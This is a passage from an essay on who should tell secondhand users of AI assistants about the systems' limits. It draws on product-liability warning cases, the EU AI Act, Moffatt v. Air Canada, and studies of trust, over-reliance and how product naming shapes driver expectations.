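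The same opinion describes an earlier case in which it was reasonable to rely on the purchaser. A ski binding manufacturer knew that its bindings did not work properly with certain boots, and taught a rental shop how to recognise and treat those boots. The manufacturer had no effective way to reach individual skiers, and the shop had its own legal duty to warn them.

The law is less settled for workplaces. According to Durrant, many courts hold that a supplier satisfies its duty to employees by warning their employer, who owes them special duties and is often better placed to warn them. The California Supreme Court expressly left the question open.

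### The separate rule for medicines

For prescription drugs and many medical devices, the maker has a duty to warn the doctor, not the patient. Courts often call this the learned intermediary doctrine. The main reason, Justice Groban writes in the California Supreme Court's opinion in *Himes v. Somatics, LLC* (2024), is that doctors can judge a treatment's risks and benefits for a particular patient and patients generally cannot.

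The maker must adequately warn doctors of every risk that is more than negligible and that the medical community does not already know about. If a doctor then does not pass the warning on to the patient, the patient has a claim against the doctor but not the maker. If the maker fails to warn the doctor, the patient can sue the maker for that failure.

Michelle Himes had electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression and alleged that it caused permanent memory loss and brain damage, risks the device's maker had not warned her doctor about. The doctor testified that he would have recommended the treatment anyway. Groban held that her claim could still succeed if she showed that the doctor would have passed on a stronger warning and that a prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment. So a person's own choice still matters when an expert chooses on their behalf, even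 in the field where the law defers most to experts.

The doctrine has exceptions. The third Restatement (1998) requires makers to warn patients directly when they know, or have reason to believe, that no doctor or other provider will be able to use the warning to reduce the risk. Mass vaccination is the standard example. LSU Law's *Mass Immunization Exception to the Learned Intermediary Defense* describes a 1968 case in which someone caught polio after a vaccination campaign. The appeals court held that the manufacturer had to warn recipients or adequately arrange for someone else to warn them, since no doctor was weighing the risks for each person. Massachusetts' highest court made another exception for oral contraceptives in 1985, partly because patients largely choose these themselves and may see the prescribing doctor only once a year.

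New Jersey added an exception for advertising. Wyeth had promoted Norplant, a contraceptive implant, to women on television and in magazines, allegedly without mentioning any dangers. In *Saray Perez, et al. v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc., et al*, Justice O'Hern (1999) held that a company that markets a drug directly to patients cannot leave the whole warning to doctors. He reasoned that the doctrine arose when patients had little say in their treatment and drug makers could not reach them, and that neither was still true. He also cited a government survey in which only a third of patients had heard from their doctors about their drugs' dangerous side effects. Few courts have followed New Jersey. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Drug & Device Bulletin* (2012) reports that the Texas Supreme Court declined to apply such an exception to the case before it.

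### Which rule fits an AI assistant

The rule for medicines fits AI assistants poorly. A doctor picks a treatment for one patient and has a professional duty to that patient. The insurer's IT department picked one assistant for all the claims staff, and nobody from IT is present when an employee asks it about a flood policy. This situation is closer to the mass vaccination clinic. The daughter who bought the companion device for her parent knows the user well, but she has no expertise in the device.

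The general rule is more useful because its three considerations can lead to different answers for different systems. The risk is minor for a hotel guest who wants blankets and serious for a parent who believes the device would notice a fall. If cars are a guide, purchasers are not very likely to pass warnings on, since most borrowers and renters did not recall anyone mentioning adaptive cruise control, let alone its limits.

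The biggest difference between AI assistants and older products is that an assistant's developer can more easily warn users directly. Special Electric could not put a label on pipe that another company made and sold. A language model writes the replies that the user reads, so its developer can train it to mention a limit when the limit matters, even if the product carries another company's name. But the developer does not know, for example, whether a particular hotel lets its room assistant grant a late checkout, and only the hotel can supply that information.

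All of these cases concerned serious physical injury. Many failures of AI assistants cause only lost time or money, and it is not settled when a chatbot counts as a product under product liability law. The cases are therefore a better guide to dividing the duty than to predicting who would win a lawsuit.

### The same chain in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, splits the duty to inform between the deployer and the provider, its term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. Many of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or help decide who receives essential services.

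Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Deployers must also tell people when certain high-risk systems make, or help make, decisions about them. Neither notice has to include the limits described in the instructions. Deployers must assign trained people to oversee the system, so some staff should learn its limits, but Article 26 does not require anyone to tell other staff about them.

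Article 50 also covers systems that are not high-risk. Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

| Provision | Who must tell whom | What they must say | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider to deployer | How to use a high-risk system, how accurate it is and when it may cause harm | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
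| Article 26, workers | Employer to workers and their representatives | That a high-risk system will be used on them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26, people affected by decisions | Deployer to the person concerned | That a high-risk system makes or assists the decision | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 50, direct interaction | Provider to the person using the system | That they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |

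The later dates come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and education, now have until December 2027. High-risk systems built into certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts, have until August 2028.

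The duty to disclose that a system is an AI was not postponed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Celebrating the AI Act delay?*, reported that Article 50 took effect in August while penalties under the high-risk rules were on hold. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, notes one deferral within Article 50, which gave older systems more time to mark the content they generate. That extension ended on 2 December 2026 and did not apply to the duty to tell people they are interacting with an AI.

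None of the three invented assistants clearly counts as high-risk, since they mostly answer questions, give reminders and pass on requests. Articles 13 and 26 will probably not help these users, even when they apply in full, unless the insurer starts using its assistant to monitor or evaluate staff. That leaves Article 50 as the only relevant duty in the table.

### Knowing that it is an AI is not knowing its limits

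The hotel guest already knows that a machine is answering, but not whether it can grant a late checkout or has only passed on the request. Knowing that it is a machine may make the guest more cautious in general, but the guest still doesn't know which replies to check.

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, which took effect in January 2025, hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must say that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed, and it does not cover administrative matters such as appointments and bills. But providers do not have to tell patients what the AI tends to get wrong, and a patient who has no reason to suspect an error is unlikely to call anyone.

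A Canadian case shows that disclosure can achieve little. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that Air Canada did not accept claims after travel. Moffatt booked flights at the full fare, applied for the reduction within a week and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

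The dispute went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate. Customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was right and another wrong, and should not have to check one against the other. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

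Both sides implicitly accepted that Moffatt was not chatting with an employee, and the decision does not record Moffatt claiming to have thought otherwise. A label reading "you are talking to an AI" would therefore probably have changed nothing. Moffatt needed to know that the chatbot could be wrong about refund rules.

The ruling rests on negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline carelessly gave a customer false information and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. It does not create a duty to disclose an AI system's limits. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them, so Rivers did not decide whether suitable terms could have protected it. Another company might respond by correcting its chatbot or by only adding a disclaimer, which may or may not change what customers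 do.

### What people are owed when they did not choose

US product law gives secondhand users much the same protection as purchasers, but there is a moral argument that they are owed more. People who did not choose a system have not accepted its risks, and often they cannot stop using it without losing something important. Anyone who exposes people to such risks owes them more care than they would owe volunteers. Telling people about a system's limits is an easy way to provide that care, so makers and deployers should do more to inform secondhand users than to inform purchasers.

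The claim about accepting risks separates the two groups less sharply than it seems to, because accepting a risk requires some knowledge of it, and the car surveys suggest that many purchasers have little. But purchasers could have asked questions, compared products or walked away, and that opportunity seems to matter even if they did not use it. An insurer that ignored the administrator's guide has less reason to complain than an employee who never saw it.

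Some people can also stop using a system more easily than others. Most US workers are not strictly required to use AI, so they can presumably do the work another way, if more slowly. The hotel guest can ring the front desk. The parent can switch off the companion device, but she would lose her medicine reminders. Even people who are free to stop using a system will not see a plausible wrong answer as a reason to stop. Not knowing a system's limits therefore makes it harder to stop using it, which is probably the best reason to think secondhand users are owed that information.

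Employees also risk being blamed for the system's mistakes. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, notes that the law expects doctors to understand their tools well enough to use them with reasonable care. But users of AI decision aids often cannot foresee the errors, so courts may find the user not at fault and leave the injured person without compensation. If a claims handler rejects a valid claim because the assistant misread the policy, either the handler takes the blame for a tool that somebody else chose, or the policyholder may bear the loss. A handler who knew which clauses the assistant tends to misread would have a better chance of preventing both.

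Users who cannot refuse an AI system are owed more than a warning, because being told about a risk does not mean they have accepted it. Tschider (2024) argues in *Humans Outside the Loop* that companies already use contract terms to make consumers supervise AI they cannot understand, and that this human involvement can then shield the company from liability. Deployers could misuse a duty to inform in the same way, by claiming that every warning transfers responsibility to the user. People who cannot refuse the system should therefore also have a way to act on a warning, such as asking a colleague to check an answer, and the warning should not reduce what the company owes them when the system fails.

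### Objections

All users should probably end up knowing the same things about a system's limits, since a missed exclusion can harm a purchaser as much as anyone else. But someone who was given the manual may need to be told less than someone who was not, and an email to the administrator reaches only the administrator. In practice, the system usually cannot determine whether the person typing chose it, and many people who did choose it have read very little. Makers would do best to design for someone who has seen nothing, which would help purchasers too. The fact that some users did not choose the system is therefore a better reason to tell them directly than to tell them something different.

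It seems fairer to divide the duty between developer and deployer by what each knows than to place it on the deployer alone. The developer would answer for what the model does badly everywhere, and the deployer for limits that come from its own settings, documents and staffing. This division matters most when the purchaser is a relative, like the daughter, who has neither kind of knowledge. A developer might also object that the duty belongs only to the deployer, since the insurer selected the assistant, wrote its system prompt and employs the staff. Rivers held Air Canada responsible without asking who had built the chatbot, and under the rule for medicines, the maker has to warn only the doctor. But that rule protects only makers who have adequately warned the doctor, and a deployer cannot pass on failure rates that the developer has not measured or disclosed.

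An employee who agrees to do a job with the employer's equipment, or a guest who chooses a hotel, plausibly consents only to what they could have expected at the time. This weakens the remaining objection, that employees and customers consent in other ways. A claims handler hired in 2019 could not have expected an assistant that arrived in 2026, and guests compare hotels by price and location, not by how often the room assistant is wrong. Himes had also agreed to her treatment, and the court still let her argue that a prudent person with a proper warning would have refused.

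The objection is stronger when an employer describes the tool and its known problems before people take the job, or when little is at stake, as with the blankets. It is weakest for the parent, who made no agreement with anyone about the device and may be counting on it to notice if she falls.

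## Trust that does not match performance

The parent who counts on her companion device to notice a fall trusts it too much. A claims handler who has ignored the insurer's assistant since seeing it misread one policy may trust it too little. Neither of them chose the system, but whether that explains their mistakes depends partly on the difference between what people think of a system and what they do with it.

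### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an act

Researchers studied this difference in autopilots and factory controls long before language models existed. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that work in *Trust in automation* and defined trust as someone's attitude that a person or machine will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is what they then do, such as leaving the autopilot on or sending the letter the assistant drafted. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator who trusts a machine may still not use it if there is no time to switch it on or if doing so takes more effort than it saves.

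People also rely on systems they distrust. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), a small interview study, students trusted human experts more than AI but turned to AI more often, because it was always available and nobody would think less of them for asking. One student knew that AI makes mistakes but used it "way more than I probably should". At work, people may use AI because they are told to. *Algorithmic anxiety*, which draws on workers' online posts, quotes an engineer at a Microsoft vendor who called the company's AI almost always wrong on technical matters and said staff could be fired for not using it. This is one anecdote, but a survey that asked only about use would have counted the engineer as a successful adopter. Across 17 countries that Melbourne Business School surveyed in late 2022 and again later, trust in AI tended to fall even as the share of employees who said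 their organisation used it rose from 34% to 71%.

The usual names for the two mistakes come from *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

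Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate part of a job without enough thought for how people will perform the rest. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This is the closest the older work comes to the secondhand user, because it recognizes that an operator's mistake can result from someone else's decision. But they defined "use" as voluntary, with the operator deciding when to turn the automation on or off. An employee who must use an assistant can decide only whether to accept each answer.

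Trust can also be right on average but wrong in particular cases. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and a system's overall capability, and "resolution" for how far trust changes when capability changes. A handler who trusts the assistant equally on simple motor policies and complicated flood exclusions has poor resolution. Functional specificity means attaching trust to one function rather than the whole system, as when a hotel guest trusts the room assistant to play music but not to arrange a late checkout. A manual would probably help most with specificity, since manuals tend to go through a product function by function, but the secondhand user hasn't seen it.

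### Counting right and wrong acceptances

An AI system's advice is right or wrong, and the user accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which examines how researchers measure reliance, calls accepting wrong advice "over-reliance" and rejecting right advice "under-reliance". Reliance is appropriate when the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice.

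Suppose the insurer's assistant answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. An employee accepts 65 of the right answers and 27 of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers (70) | Wrong answers (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (92) | 65: appropriate | 27: over-reliance |
| Rejected (8) | 5: under-reliance | 3: appropriate |

The employee's reliance is appropriate in 65 + 3 = 68 cases. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 70, because the employee rejected three wrong answers but also five right ones. A higher score would not necessarily mean better judgement. If a new model got 90 answers right and the employee accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the score would rise to about 85, still below the 90 from accepting everything.

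Whether this employee relies on the assistant too much depends on the definition, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three that researchers use. Under the first, reliance is excessive if people accept answers more often than the system is right. This employee's reliance clearly is, because they accept 92% of answers and only 70% are right. Under the second, reliance is excessive if people accept wrong answers more often than right ones. The employee narrowly avoids this, accepting 90% of wrong answers and 93% of right ones. The third and strictest definition compares how often people give up a correct view of their own for a wrong suggestion with how often they give up a mistaken view for a right one, so it requires knowing what they would have answered alone. It seems the most useful of the three for claims staff, because an experienced handler who defers to a wrong answer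 sets aside knowledge that a new recruit never had.

None of these counts reflects how serious each mistake is. A handler who rejects a right answer may spend an extra ten minutes with the policy document, while one who accepts a wrong answer may cause a policyholder to lose a valid claim.

In experiments, people rely on AI both too much and too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports over-reliance rates of 35–37% and under-reliance rates of 41–42% on one of its tasks. In a further comparison, over-reliance rates were 27–30% and under-reliance rates 41–45% whether participants used AI every week or less often, which suggests that general experience with AI does little to help. Someone who has used one particular assistant for months might still do better with it.

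### How people read a model's confidence

Users who don't know a subject have little except the wording of an AI system's answer to help them decide whether to accept it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much people can tell from the wording about whether an answer is right.

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Researchers can often read these probabilities, but users normally see only the finished answer. On a multiple-choice question, the probability the model assigns to C, compared with A, B and D, measures its confidence in C. Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 people in the United States, showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They chose questions on which the model's confidence ranged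 from low to high, so the set was harder than the questions people ask in everyday use.

They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). This sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose someone rates 60 answers at 90% and 45 (75%) are right. They rate the other 40 at 60% and 25 (62.5%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.10.

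However, a person who rated every one of those 100 answers at 70% would have a calibration error of zero but no idea which answers to check. So the researchers also measured discrimination, meaning how reliably people are more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. They used the area under the curve, as DeGuzman and Donmez did with car owners. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure.

| Model and questions | Answers right | Discrimination by the model's own probabilities | Discrimination by people reading its explanations |
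|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short trivia answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities held much information about which answers were wrong, but very little of it reached the people reading the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, people also thought the models were more accurate than they were.

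In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the barest replies gave only the answer and a phrase about certainty, in about nine words. Participants had the least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the most in those that began "I am sure". Across all three models, they also had more confidence in long explanations than in short ones, and more in short ones than in bare replies, although length did not indicate accuracy. The extra words did not help people spot errors; discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare replies.

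Answer length matters for secondhand users because a deployer can set it in a system prompt that these users never see. An insurer that asks its assistant for thorough explanations could unintentionally make its staff more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's tone matched its internal confidence, by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not. Most participants knew little about the subjects and picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who have another way to find the right one. The claims handler can open the policy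 and the guest can ring the front desk, but the parent asking about her tablets late at night may have nobody to ask until morning.

The three models are old, and current models get far more of such questions right. People who assume an answer is correct will therefore be wrong less often. That probably reduces the overconfidence, but it doesn't help people tell which answers are wrong.

In experiments, people also responded to how certain a system appeared. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 participants made decisions with an AI system's advice and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 7. In a statistical comparison, the system's stated certainty accounted for about 12% of the variation, while the actual correctness of its advice accounted for 3%. Average confidence stayed between 5.6 and 5.8 even when the advice was wrong,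 and the kind of explanation participants received made no difference.

More detail about uncertainty can even reassure people. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays that marked a model's uncertainty at different levels of detail. People who saw it marked on individual tokens (words and word fragments) agreed with the AI more and were surer of their final answers than people who saw a coarser display. One explanation is that fine detail looks like rigour, though the experiment did not test that. In every version, people were somewhat more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, and the format did not change the size of that difference.

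Research on hedging in language models goes back at least to a 2024 conference paper by Kim and colleagues on first-person expressions of uncertainty, which *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites as earlier work. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier research in which hedging lowered people's confidence and made them accept fewer answers, but did not make their decisions more accurate.

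The insurance example shows how that can happen. Suppose the assistant hedges every answer, and the employee accepts 55 right answers and 23 wrong ones. Over-reliance falls from 27 cases to 23, but appropriate reliance also falls, from 68 to 62. If the assistant instead hedged mainly when it was likely to be wrong, and the employee accepted 62 right answers and 12 wrong ones, appropriate reliance would rise to 80.

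People also differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean, according to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Percentages are more precise, the paper notes, though harder to interpret and act on. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports that citations can raise trust even when the cited sources barely support the answer.

Past performance seems to matter more than any of this. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* cites an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which a system's stated confidence changed what people believed about its answers, but the accuracy they had observed more strongly affected whether they accepted those answers. This is reassuring only if users can tell when the system is wrong, and they can't see that it has missed an exclusion.

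### Deference and avoidance

The participants in these experiments did not pick the model either. In that respect they were secondhand users, so the findings on wording and length should also apply to people whose employer or daughter chose the system. The experiments cannot show whether participants would have read the model's answers differently if they had chosen it themselves.

People who did not choose a system may defer to whoever did. An employee may assume that the IT department tested the assistant, and a parent may trust a device because she trusts the daughter who chose it. In Lee and See's model, reputation, gossip and the surrounding organisation all shape people's beliefs about a machine. Deferring is sensible if the person who chose the system examined it carefully, but the car surveys give reason to doubt that many purchasers do. A parent with good reason to trust her daughter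 may therefore trust a device whose limits the daughter never learned.

There is little evidence on how common this is. *Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams*, a set of four experiments with about 1,100 people, found that participants moved towards an AI's advice more when a human team member's view agreed with it. An employer's decision to buy an assistant might work as a weaker endorsement of the same kind, though the buyer, unlike a colleague who agrees about a particular case, has not looked at that case.

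The opposite effect is avoidance. Reactance theory holds that people who feel their freedom is threatened resist to restore it. *Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* applies the theory to compulsory running and cites several studies in which resentment at mandatory technology was associated with worse attitudes and less intention to use it. Those studies were not about AI, and an employee who resents having to use the assistant could still judge its performance accurately.

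The same imposed system can also produce both reactions in one workplace. Aalto University's *It's Amazing* describes a study that followed a company as it introduced an AI tool. The researchers separated what staff thought of the tool from how they felt about it. Some staff trusted it on both counts and some on neither. Others thought well of it but felt uneasy, and others felt good about it without having thought-out reasons.

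Large workplace surveys find that many employees accept AI output carelessly and many avoid AI. In a survey by Melbourne Business School and the consultancy KPMG, 66% of employees said they had used AI output without evaluating it, 56% had made mistakes at work because of AI, and half felt they would be left behind if they did not use it. These figures cover free public tools that employees found themselves as well as tools from employers. Only 42% used employer-provided tools. If the 66% and the 42% are shares of the same group, at least 24% had used output unchecked without using any tool from their employer, so carelessness is not confined to imposed systems.

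University of Georgia's *Using AI at work* reports a Henley Business School survey of 2,900 full-time workers, 63% of whom sometimes chose not to use AI tools available to them. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* cites a WalkMe survey, which found that more than half of white-collar employees abandon their AI tools and go back to manual work. WalkMe has a commercial interest in that result because it sells software meant to help staff adopt new tools. Some of this avoidance must be good judgement, since a person who has found the assistant unreliable on flood policies ought to stop asking it about them.

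Workers often lack official guidance that might correct either tendency. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption in the Workplace Accelerates, but Trust Gap Remains* reports another vendor survey, by Idealis and CivicScience, in which only 40% of US workers said their company had clear guidelines on generative AI. None of these surveys separates people who chose their tool from people who were given it, so they cannot show that imposing a system causes deference or avoidance.

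### Experiments on control and compulsion

Several experiments vary how much say people have. The best known concern algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms people. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) cites the authors' earlier finding that most people will use an algorithm they know nothing about, but often switch to a human's forecasts once they have seen it err. By that account, mistakes reduce trust only when people notice them, and one noticed in an assistant's first week could do lasting damage.

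In experiments from 2016, participants predicted how well high-school students had done on a maths test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use a statistical model whose forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a laboratory study of 288 people, 32% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

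A larger online study, with 816 people, varied how much participants could adjust a model's predictions. When they could not adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model. When they could adjust them by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. Participants wanted some control, but the amount made little difference to their choice. Those who could make adjustments also predicted better, because more of them used the model.

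In the last study, Dietvorst and colleagues had 818 participants make a first round of forecasts with a model. Half had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, and the rest could adjust them. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more likely to think the model was better than they were, and more willing to use an algorithm afterwards. Since everyone had the same model, its performance can't explain the difference. Having no control seems to have lowered people's opinion of it.

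This supports the idea that imposed systems get less trust than their performance justifies. However, letting people adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles raised acceptance almost as much as letting them adjust it by 10, even though a 2-percentile change can't correct a serious error. That was harmless because the model beat most people's own forecasts. If nobody has measured an assistant's accuracy on this insurer's policies, a token amount of control might lead people to trust it more than they should. The effect may also matter less for some assistants than others, since a handler can already rewrite every sentence of a drafted letter, whereas a hotel guest can't edit the request that the room assistant sends to housekeeping.

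Forcing people to use an AI system can reduce disuse, at least where they see results. In *How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption*, Cao, Hu and colleagues describe a 2019 field experiment at an online education company in China. The company had an algorithm that matched prospective students with teachers for a trial class. Sales staff used it for about 21% of bookings and tended to save it for less promising customers. For three weeks, the company made 59 of them use it for every booking, barred 53 from using it and let 59 decide. Over the following month, when all of them could choose again, having been forced to use the algorithm raised that group's use by 15.8 percentage points, an increase of roughly three-quarters on its earlier rate.

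Cao and colleagues attribute this to learning rather than habit, because the staff whose sales improved most during the three weeks increased their use most. They also began to use the algorithm for better prospects. Before the experiment, they had avoided using it on these cases, which would have shown them how well it worked. Claims staff who try an assistant only on trivial letters could likewise fail to learn how well it works.

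The sales staff could learn because they soon found out whether a trial class had led to a purchase. Forcing people to use an assistant whose mistakes stay hidden might make them accept it more without making them any better informed about it. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, by one of the researchers, says that the experience builds trust. That is a reasonable inference, but the experiment recorded use, not trust. Another of the researchers warns in the CUHK Business School article that pressure without a clear context may increase resistance.

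*Navigating AI Convergence in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teams* comes closest to directly testing imposed advice. In its facial recognition and hiring tasks, people were more likely to accept an AI's advice when they had chosen to receive it than when it was forced on them. But more acceptance is an improvement only when the advice is right. The choice was also about whether to hear from the AI, not which AI to use.

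Maisch, Bipp and Walczok (2026), in *The role of (voluntary) large language model use and individual needs*, compared compulsory and optional use of a language model. They asked 505 German workers to choose tasks for a new job and write an advertisement for it. They randomly assigned some to use ChatGPT, some to work without it and the rest to decide for themselves. People who had to use it rated their freedom to make decisions at 2.72 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.60 for those who could choose and 3.45 for those without it. They also gave the new job fewer enriching tasks, an average of 2.20 out of four, compared with 2.68 and 2.67 in the other two groups.

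People told to use ChatGPT may have taken its suggestions with less thought, and they did report having less information to process. But the researchers measured neither trust nor reliance. They also removed 17 people who were told to use ChatGPT and didn't, while the group with a choice could include people who never opened it. Some of the benefit of choice may therefore come from less use of ChatGPT. The 17 removals also show that some people avoided a tool they had been told to use, even in a short online experiment.

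Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a far larger experiment, in which 70,000 job applicants got a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Here too, the choice was whether to deal with an AI at all.

We know of no experiment that compares people who chose an AI system with people who were given the same one, though it would not be hard to run. Researchers could let some participants choose between two assistants that have different names but run on the same model. They could assign an assistant to everyone else and tell half of that group that their employer had selected it. Because everyone would use the same model, better-informed participants could not gain an advantage by picking a better product. Researchers could then compare how often each group accepted right and wrong answers. A group that accepted more of both would be showing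 deference, while one that accepted fewer of both would be showing avoidance.

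## Product names, autonomy levels and standing disclaimers

Before their first request, a secondhand user may know only the product's name, a slogan such as the "Just ask" on the hotel's card, and perhaps a notice that AI can make mistakes. Some researchers would also give users a grade showing how much the system does without human involvement. Names, grades and notices stay the same whatever the user asks, and they can reach people who never see a manual.

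### What the driving levels ask of a person

The best-known autonomy levels are for cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades driving automation from Level 0, where the driver does everything, to Level 5. The table is based on *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety.

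| SAE level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls either speed or lane position | Drive, with some help |
| 2 | Controls both at once | Watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment |
| 3 | Drives itself in limited conditions | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives itself in limited conditions and never needs rescuing there | Nothing, within those conditions |
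| 5 | Drives itself in all conditions | Nothing |

The biggest change for the person comes between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2 the person is still the driver, even while the car steers, brakes and accelerates. At Level 3 the car drives, and the person may look away until it signals them to take over.

An autonomy level gives a much poorer idea of what a particular car can do. In 2020, Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise were both at Level 2. Autopilot changed lanes when the driver pressed a button, while Super Cruise left lane changes to the driver. To check that drivers were paying attention, Autopilot required them to move the wheel now and then, and Super Cruise followed their gaze with a camera. Someone who borrowed either car and knew only its level would know to watch the road, but not whether the car could change lanes.

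### One system under two names

Singer and Jenness tested whether the way people learn about a system changes what they expect from it. They recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The test car was a 2018 Cadillac with Super Cruise. The researchers hid the maker's logos and gave the system one of two invented names. Some drivers learned about "DriveAssist" from materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The others learned about "AutonoDrive" from materials that stressed its abilities and how much effort it would save. Within each group, some drivers read a printed guide, some watched a video and some had a demonstration on the road.

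Both versions contained the same important safety information and nothing false, but they presented it differently. A photograph in the DriveAssist guide showed a driver with hands resting near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive driver was smiling with both hands behind their head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded enthusiastic until he reached the system's limits, which he read quickly and flatly.

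After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers knew that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over. But when the researchers described eight possible collisions, such as one with a deer walking towards the lane, the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid each one without the driver's help. In most of them, the system probably would not have done enough. The AutonoDrive drivers were also more willing to eat or hold a phone to their ear while using the system.

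Everyone then drove about 31 miles of freeway with the system.

| During or after the drive | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that the system does not respond to vehicles alongside | 84% | 44% |
| Knew that it does not respond to vehicles behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |
| Thought the name made the system sound more capable than it is | 11% | 42% |

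Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, so the time drivers spent with their hands off the wheel measures confidence rather than misuse. The researchers also timed how quickly drivers took the wheel when the system unexpectedly handed back control. More drivers in the AutonoDrive group were slow to do so, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researcher in the passenger seat sometimes intervened.

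Using the system did not correct people's mistakes. After the drive, the two groups differed significantly on only three of the eight collisions, mainly because the DriveAssist drivers had become more confident. The share of them who wrongly thought the car would slow down for a tight curve rose from 27% to 62%. Singer and Jenness point out that the drivers met few situations that could have proved them wrong. They cite an earlier simulator study by Beggiato and Krems in which drivers' beliefs became more accurate over several trips, and those who had heard exaggerated claims ended up trusting the system least. The insurer's staff are probably more like the freeway drivers, because they rarely find out that a summary missed something.

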